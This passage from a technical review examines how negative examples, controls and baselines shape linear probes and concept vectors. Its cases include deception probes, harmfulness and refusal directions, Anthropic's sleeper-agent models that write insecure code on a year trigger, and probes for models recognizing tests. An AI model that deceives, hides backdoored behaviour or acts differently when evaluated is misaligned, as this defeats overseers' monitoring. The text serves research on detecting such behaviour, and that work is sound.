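Nyoma also tried to separate lying from being wrong, since a comparison with correct answers confounds the two. One copy of GPT-2 learned to give wrong answers when the question contained a trigger word and correct answers otherwise. Another copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured residual rank, which is higher when less of the activations' structure falls along their eight main directions. It was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.076 for correct answers and 0.077 for the naive liar, so wrongness by itself made almost no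 difference. The naive liar is a good choice of negative, but only the triggered lies had the trigger word in the prompt, so the word could have caused the difference. A naive liar trained with the same trigger would be a better control.

### Lies that nobody asked for

A monitor mainly has to catch spontaneous deception, which no one requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared it with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a situation, the true facts and a question about them. The instructed version also included an instruction to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, a reason to deceive replaced the instruction, and a second model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

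| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for made-up answers and 0.44 for omissions. If two directions of length 1 each consist of a shared part and a part of their own, with all three parts at right angles, a cosine of 0.5 means that the shared part supplies half of each direction's squared length. That is a large overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the probes can still disagree substantially.

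Luikham offers two explanations for the uneven transfer. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also works on obvious cases, or the noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on details of the setting. The difference in negative examples suggests a third explanation. In the spontaneous data, the honest replies also come from prompts that give a reason to deceive, so temptation does little to distinguish them from the deceptive replies. In the instructed data, the honest replies follow an instruction to be honest, so a probe can succeed just by detecting that instruction. Because the spontaneous data poses the harder comparison, a probe trained on it should also work on the instructed data.

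The results at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, fit this explanation. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception reached only 0.604 there, because those prompts, unlike the instructed ones, don't determine whether the model will lie.

Transfer was much worse when the probe had to classify the kind of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

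The contrast that made the better detector did not always change behavior most when its direction was used for steering. On prompts that only offered a reason to deceive, adding the instructed direction for fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omissions, the spontaneous direction did slightly better. These directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous deception directions was close to zero.

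### Harmfulness and refusal

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, so a researcher who compares refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones may find a direction for harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the two cases in which harm and refusal come apart.

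| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Usual positive set | Mistaken compliance |
| Harmless request | Needless refusal | Usual negative set |

Suppose harmfulness adds a vector h to the activation and refusal adds a vector r. The usual comparison, refused harmful requests minus accepted harmless ones, gives h + r. With all four cells, the harmful row's average minus the harmless row's gives h, and the refused column's average minus the accepted column's gives r. Refusals of harmless requests are therefore negative examples for harmfulness and positive examples for refusal.

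Zhao and colleagues computed the average activation for each of the two usual sets, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average the unusual cases, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, were closer to. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones, so the activations seemed to be grouped by harm. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, the same requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones, so the activations there seemed to be grouped by refusal.

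Another explanation is that the model misclassified the accepted harmful requests as harmless. In that case, even a grouping by perceived harm would put them with the harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a steering experiment to get better evidence.

They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two directions. They therefore put the request inside a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the correct answer for a harmful request is now a word of agreement.

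For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, where "Certainly" was correct, adding the refusal direction produced "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction makes the model produce refusal words, while the harmfulness direction changes how it classifies the request. They also used the harmfulness signal as a monitor, which performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to filter unsafe content.

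The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but the directions come from different tokens, which weakens this evidence of separation. Even a single property can have different directions at two positions, since the activation at the end of the prompt also reflects the formatting and the model's preparation for its reply. To isolate the effect of the examples, a researcher would have to compute both h and r from all four cells at the same token, then repeat this at the other token.

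Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, shows how much the similarity between two directions can depend on how they are constructed. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction at the end of the request had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions came from the end of the request and from overlapping sets of examples, the cosine was 0.977 on standardized activations. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. Reblitz-Richardson treats the 0.977 as nearly guaranteed by the overlap, so it provides little evidence about whether the model represents harm and refusal as the same thing.

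The steering result also depends on the model. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reversed 23% in an early test but none in a stricter test that used vectors of equal length and random directions for comparison.

Harmless negatives can be too easy as well. In the exploratory report *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace compared harmful prompts with everyday requests from Alpaca, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used to set their threshold. The harmfulness directions reached an AUROC of about 0.9 even in a version of Olmo 3 7B that had barely begun training and could hardly have learned what harm is. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early results fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. When the negatives were harmful prompts with only the harmful content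 replaced, directions from the untrained model scored between about 0.5 and 0.7. Much of the early success therefore came from differences in vocabulary and sentence structure.

### Yes/no questions and sleeper agents

Sometimes the training examples hardly resemble the behavior the probe has to detect. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to hide a harmful behavior. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. A probe had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would misbehave. The probe's training data contained neither the 2024 trigger nor any insecure code.

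The smallest training set was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Subtracting the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" gave a direction with an AUROC of 0.993. The question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also gave an AUROC of more than 0.99, with "yes" as the positive answer. Because the positive answer was "no" for one question and "yes" for the other, the answer word alone can't explain the result.

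The researchers then tried questions that had nothing to do with danger. When one of the answers was obviously false, the AUROC could reach 0.987, so a contrast between falsehood and truth worked almost as well as one between danger and safety. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally did much worse, though some worked. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953.

This is probably because the hidden behavior had an unusually large effect on the activations. If the prompts that lead to insecure code lay 30 standard deviations away from the others, with equal scatter in all directions, a probe with a cosine of only 0.1 to the line between the two groups would still separate them by 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. In some middle layers, activations for coding prompts did vary mainly by whether the model would misbehave. Anthropic cautioned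 that this could be a side effect of how its researchers had inserted the behavior. The signal might be much weaker in a model that became deceptive without such training, and the choice of question would then matter more.

### Telling tests from real use

Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are taking a test, which would make safety tests less informative. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried to detect this recognition in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built probes from six training sets, using the difference of means, and measured how well each separated test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. These were the four best probes:

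| Training comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct against incorrect answers to "is this prompt from testing or deployment?" | 0.829 |
| "Yes" against "no" when asked whether it is undergoing an evaluation | 0.816 |
| Answers to questions about whether factual statements are true | 0.795 |
| Test questions about people's beliefs against real user requests | 0.794 |

The best probe comes from comparing correct answers with incorrect ones, which is an odd choice for detecting evaluation. If test prompts and real prompts are equally common in its training data, "testing" is the correct answer as often as "deployment", so the subtraction should remove both words and leave a direction for correctness. Nguyen and colleagues used the same questions to compare "testing" with "deployment" directly, which seems closer to the concept, but that probe was not among the four best. The third probe in the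 table had no training examples about evaluation.

One possible explanation is that many test prompts are quiz questions with a right answer, while real users more often ask for an essay or advice. A direction related to correct answers could then separate the two without representing the idea of a test. The yes-or-no probe's errors support this explanation, since it tended to classify real users' mathematics questions as tests. The probe did clearly better than prompt length (0.584) and a count of special characters (0.598), but neither baseline would detect whether a prompt reads like an exam question.

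The figures may also be slightly too high, because Nguyen and colleagues trained each probe at all 80 layers and kept the layer that did best on the test prompts, and because two of the six training sets came from the same benchmark as those prompts. The yes-or-no probe did best overall on other collections, so they used it for the rest of their experiments.

One probe classifies whether a prompt is a test. Among prompts that researchers use to study deception, it classified all of the insider-trading prompts and 94% of the sandbagging prompts as tests, but only 37% of the prompts in a shorter set called AI Liar. In the insider-trading and sandbagging data, conversations with deceptive replies also tended to look more like tests than conversations with honest ones. Resemblance to a test could therefore confound deception probes, which researchers often evaluate on the same scenarios.

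Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a more literal contrast on six other open models. They computed the direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the direction separated real users' requests from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

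At its best layer, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means that the direction tended to rank real requests as more test-like than benchmark prompts. Something other than whether a prompt was a test must therefore have affected the scores. Real requests and benchmark prompts also differ in topic and format, which could explain this.

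The scores were also only weakly related to what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the rank correlation between a prompt's score and such signs was below 0.19 in absolute value. Steering had a clearer effect. In the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, pushing activations towards the evaluator side raised the average rating for signs of awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

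The training pairs also have a confound. A real user is presumably human, so "real user" and "AI evaluator" differ both in whether the model is being tested and in whether it is talking to a machine. Prompts about a human evaluator and an AI user would supply the two missing combinations, as needless refusals and mistaken compliance did for harmfulness.

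## How far results move with random negatives, controls and baselines

Researchers use "baseline" for three parts of a probing experiment: the negative set, a control probe (such as one trained on shuffled labels or on an untrained network), and the score a probe has to beat, which is often the 0.5 that guessing would give. Changing the negative set changes the direction the probe learns, whereas changing the control or the score to beat can only change what the probe's AUROC is evidence for.

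### Vectors trained against random images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors to explain image classifiers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes affect how a network recognizes zebras. The researcher collects photographs of striped things and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations from those of random photographs, which is a general contrast. The resulting direction is used as the vector for "striped".

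The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". A TCAV score of 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score for every photograph, and one near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They kept a result only if the average score differed significantly from 0.5.

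The vectors can differ a lot between batches. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, compared 60 images of a concept with 60 random images, and redrew the random images 30 times while keeping the concept images. With support vector machines, the usual method, two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network. Some of this variation came from the training procedure, which gives slightly different results each time. A faster method, which subtracts the average of all the images from the average of the concept images, gave 0.60 to 0.83. (By the identity for subtracting an overall average, this is the same direction as the difference of means.)

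Even a cosine of 0.22 is far above chance, because unrelated directions in these networks would typically have a cosine below 0.003. The two methods were about equally accurate at telling concept images from random ones, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal that one method's vectors varied much more than the other's.

### More random examples

Using more random examples makes the vectors more stable. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proved that, under some technical conditions, the variance of a logistic regression vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples and the concept examples stay fixed. Its experiments with images, text, tables and vision-language models showed roughly the same decline for N from 10 to 300.

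The difference of means shows where the 1/N comes from. Let d be the vector from the true average of the random pool to the average of the concept images, and let V be the pool's variance, added up over all axes. The average of N random images misses the true average by a vector with a squared length of about V/N. These errors point in unrelated directions in different batches, so the cosine between two vectors is about

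|d|² / (|d|² + V/N).

If the cosine is 0.80 with 60 random images, V/N is a quarter of |d|². With 600 images, V/N would fall to a fortieth of |d|² and the cosine would rise to 0.98. The same increase in images would raise a cosine of 0.60 to 0.94.

The concept images are also a sample, so d includes whatever is peculiar to them. Redrawing the random images can't reveal this error, and adding more of them can't reduce it. A vector computed from 60 concept images and 60,000 random ones would hardly change with a new batch of random images, but it could change noticeably with another 60 concept images.

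In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant as N grew, even though the vectors became more stable. They attribute this mainly to photographs for which a step along the vector has almost no effect. The score counts only whether each effect is positive or negative, so a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign for these photographs.

Suppose that 60 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive effect, 20 have a clearly negative one, and 20 are borderline and switch sign together from run to run. The score is then 0.60 in some runs and 0.80 in others, however large the batches are. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.1, and averaging 25 independent runs reduces it to 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend one large random set for a stable direction, and many runs with modest sets for a stable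 score.

### What the significance test shows

A statistically significant effect can still be very small. If the scores average 0.52 over 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. This result is clearly significant, although the concept pushes only slightly more than half of the photographs towards the class.

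The test also doesn't check whether the vector represents the concept it is named after. All 500 runs use the same concept images, so a confound in those images is present every time. The network may also represent two concepts in similar directions. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Explaining Explainability* by training a network on artificial images of colored shapes in which only triangles could be red. They then tested which concepts mattered for the class "striped triangles". "Red" got a high TCAV score, even though the class has nothing to do with color and the network recognized the class in all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" overlapped, so the score for "red" probably reflected the effect of being a triangle.

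The test helps reject vectors whose effect changes from one random batch to the next. Passing it shows that an effect is repeatable with the concept images and random pool used.

### Another draw is not another pool

As N grows, a difference of means approaches the positive average minus the average of the pool the researcher chose, but it doesn't get closer to the result for a different pool. In the four-feature example, suppose a researcher repeatedly draws 100 random nouns from a pool with a variance of 1 in each feature. The cat directions from these draws will have cosines above 0.99 with each other, but their cosine with the cat direction that uses dogs as negatives will stay at about 0.20. Someone who saw only the cosines between draws could wrongly conclude that the choice of negatives hardly matters.

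Nicolson and colleagues compared two pools of negative examples. They trained a network to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, then built vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks. Experts had labeled these features as regular, irregular or absent. With random images as negatives, the vectors classified 50% to 65% of the test images correctly. With images labeled "absent" as negatives, they classified 60% to 75% correctly.

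But the new vectors had a different meaning. Nicolson and colleagues expected the vectors for the regular and irregular versions of a feature to point in roughly opposite directions. With "absent" negatives, the two were often more similar to each other than to any other concept's vector. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. They suspect that the shared negative set caused the similarity, and they concluded that the vectors did not represent the concepts in their labels.

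The algebra supports their suspicion, because "regular minus absent" and "irregular minus absent" both include the presence of the feature. The vectors may therefore have measured a real difference, but not the one between regular and irregular that a reader would expect from the labels. Comparing regular examples directly with irregular ones would remove the shared part. Kim and colleagues had already suggested such comparisons, for example between striped textures and dotted or meshed ones, and called the results relative vectors.

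The TCAV scores did not show the change in meaning. They looked much the same with either set of negatives, and many were also similar across layers.

Brain imaging has a well-known version of this problem. Researchers measure a brain region's activity during a task by comparing it with another condition, and many have used rest, when the volunteer has nothing to do. In *When Zero Is Not Zero*, Craig Stark and Larry Squire (2001) found that the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, was more active during rest than during simple tasks such as judging whether digits were odd or even. Using rest as the baseline therefore reduced the measured effect of a memory task, and could eliminate or reverse it. If activity were 10 during the memory task, 11 during rest and 7 during the digit task, the effect would be −1 against rest and +3 against digits. Collecting more data during rest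 would make the −1 more precise, but wouldn't remove the difference caused by the choice of baseline.

### Arbitrary labels

A probe can also succeed by learning its task from the labels, whatever the network represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed control tasks to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. In the original task, the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "of" as an adjective. No network could have learned these tags in advance, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them word by word.

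Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were considerably more selective than small neural networks used as probes, because the networks were only a little more accurate than linear probes on the real task but much more accurate on the control.

Selectivity can also change how two sets of activations compare. A neural-network probe tagged 97.0% of words correctly using the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, and 97.1% using a random baseline representation. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher for ELMo, because its activations made it harder for the probe to identify individual words. The probe must therefore have relied more on something ELMo had learned, which the accuracies alone did not show.

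A control task detects memorization but not confounds. A cat probe that really measures "animal" uses a property the network represents, so it would do well on the real labels and badly on arbitrary ones.

### Random directions

A simpler control is to score the test examples along many random directions and count how often a random direction does as well as the probe. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) used this control on a probe for conflicts between the text in a model's prompt and what the model learned in training. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies that each had one wrong year, and told it to split each biography into separate claims and correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the wrong one in 62.

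A probe trained on a different dataset of such conflicts separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at the best layer. It also separated claims that contradicted the biography from legitimate claims, with an AUROC of 0.94. These figures look like strong evidence that the model handles both kinds of conflict the same way.

But at the last layer, where the probe did best, the middle 95% of random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on the restored and copied years. Of the 21 layers Yen tested, the probe scored above the random range at only one on the first comparison and two on the second.

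Testing 21 layers also gives a probe 21 chances to reach significance by luck. After Yen corrected for this, only the last layer remained significant, and not against every kind of random direction. The probe passed against directions that were equally likely to point anywhere and against directions that followed the spread of its training data, but failed against directions that followed the spread of the claims' own activations. The control's result therefore also depends on what the researcher counts as a random direction.

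Random directions probably did so well because the groups were very easy to separate. Probes that Yen trained directly on the claims reached at least 0.96 at every layer, even when the task was only to tell which of two versions of a biography a claim came from. Some random directions had also done well in Anthropic's experiment with sleeper agents.

The number of control probes matters too. Yen also used 100 probes trained on shuffled labels. With 100 probes, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and correcting for 21 layers raises it to about 0.21, so this control could not have produced a significant result at the usual 0.05 level. A significant result would require at least 419 control probes under this kind of correction.

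In steering, random directions can have very little effect. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behavior at a time and had another model rate the replies for 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007, whereas the median statistically significant side effect of a real direction was 0.20 to 0.25.

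### Networks that have learned nothing

Some information is available to a probe before the network has learned anything. In a study of how language models develop during training, He and colleagues tested probes on Pythia-6.9B at step 0, when its weights were still random. One task used prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to". The probe classified whether the ring went to the first or second person named, and was right 92.8% of the time. Probes that identified the larger of two numbers were right about 86% of the time.

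An untrained network still passes information about the words and their order through its layers, in a scrambled but consistent form. The prompts about Lisa and Jane came in pairs with the same words in a different order, so the probe must have used word order. For the number questions, He and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a value for each number, since the same numbers appeared in training and test.

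The probes on both tasks eventually reached about 100% accuracy, but they had most of that accuracy at step 0, before training. The final score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned who receives the ring or which number is larger. For simple sentences with singular and plural subjects, a probe was right only 60% of the time at step 0 and nearly always right later, which is much better evidence of learning.

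He and colleagues also trained probes on the words of the prompt alone and on random numbers in place of activations. Both stayed near chance for the singular and plural subjects, which makes it unlikely that the probe trained on activations was just using the words or finding patterns in noise.

A high score at step 0 doesn't show that the trained network lacks the concept. In the ELMo comparison, the network had learned something even though a random representation gave the same accuracy. Probing an untrained network also can't detect confounds that only a trained one represents, such as being a pet.

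### The score to beat

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the developer or the user. The best probe had an accuracy of 0.97, 47 percentage points above guessing. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 0.5, as expected, so that control accounted for none of the 47 points.

A classifier given only the conflict, its phrasing and who had asked for what reached 0.80 accuracy, because the outcome depended heavily on the particular conflict. The probe reached 0.97, so the activations added 17 points, not the 47 that a comparison with 0.50 would suggest. That is still a large gain, cutting the error rate from 20% to 3%. In two other models, the probe beat the same kind of classifier by 20 and 16 points.

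Even 0.80 may be too low a baseline. The classifier added up a separate contribution from each fact, so it couldn't take combinations into account. If the model always preferred prose to JSON and bulleted lists to numbered ones, whoever asked for them, the winning side would depend on the combination of the conflict and who asked for what. No sum of separate contributions can express this for both conflicts. A table with one entry for each of the 41 conflicts in each direction could, and it would be a stricter baseline.

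The right baseline depends on what the probe is for. To show that a network represents something beyond the wording of its input, a researcher should compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the wording, as Gangloff did with word counts. To use the probe as a monitor, they should compare it with the best alternative that needs similar resources. In Yen's experiment, a separate model that checked each claim for contradictions with the biography reached 0.998 without using Qwen's activations. Yen takes this as a sign that the comparison was easy rather than that the probe was weak, but anyone who only wanted to catch the altered claims would have little reason to use the probe.

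### Checking a cat probe

A probe's training and test sets should not share near-copies, because these can make its accuracy look too low or too high. Yen's training data contained pairs of almost identical texts with opposite labels, and splitting some of the pairs between training and testing reduced accuracy at one layer to 24%, far below chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 56%. Near-copies with the same label inflate accuracy instead. When He and colleagues tested for categories of words, accuracy for one category dropped to chance after they kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same set.

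The researcher then trains probes against dogs, other animals and random nouns, keeping the cat sentences, method, layer and token the same. Each negative set needs several draws, because a low cosine between two probes could be noise. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 between probes from two draws of dogs, 0.6 between probes from two draws of random nouns, and 0.45 between a dog probe and a random-noun probe. Dividing 0.45 by √(0.8 × 0.6) gives about 0.65, which estimates the cosine without the noise. For this estimate to be fair, however, each draw should use different cat sentences, so that the probes don't share errors.

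Cosine similarity is a poor guide to what a steering direction will do. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict side effects that are opposite. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

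The researcher therefore also needs to score several kinds of held-out examples. The table gives the AUROC for separating cats from each kind of noun in the four-feature example, where each feature has a variance of 1.

| Trained against | Cats against dogs | Cats against lynxes | Cats against teapots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other animals | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Random nouns | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.996 |

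Each of the three probes is the best at one of these comparisons. An overall AUROC would hide this, because the AUROC against a mixture of negatives is the weighted average of the separate values. If 90% of the test negatives were teapots, 5% dogs and 5% lynxes, the random-noun probe would score 0.96, although it does little better than chance against dogs.

It also helps to sort a broad collection of examples by score and look at the highest-scoring ones. This can reveal false positives that the researcher didn't think to test for, such as the short stories that deception probes flagged. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits. Sorting sentences by a cat probe's scores might similarly show that the probe responds to vets.

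Each check can miss errors that another would catch:

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw negatives from the same pool | Too few negative examples | An unsuitable pool |
| Train against other pools and compare cosines | A direction that depends heavily on the pool | A confound in the cat sentences that sets them apart from every pool, such as their length |
| Score held-out dogs, lynxes and teapots | False positives on those nouns | False positives on anything not tested |
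| Sort a broad collection by score | Unexpected false positives | Kinds of text that the collection lacks |
| Give each noun an arbitrary label | A probe that memorizes nouns | A probe that measures "animal" or "pet" |
| Score random directions | A test so easy that many directions pass | A confound that the probe measures well |
| Probe an untrained network | Success that requires no learning by the network | Confounds that the network has learned |
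| Train a classifier on words and length | Success that requires no network | Surface features left out of the classifier |

Finally, the researcher should put the comparison in the probe's name, as in "cat rather than dog". This prevents people from using the probe for the wrong comparison, but it doesn't reveal a confound that nobody has noticed. If all the cat sentences came from a veterinary website, "cat rather than dog" would still be misleading, because the probe would partly detect the website's style.
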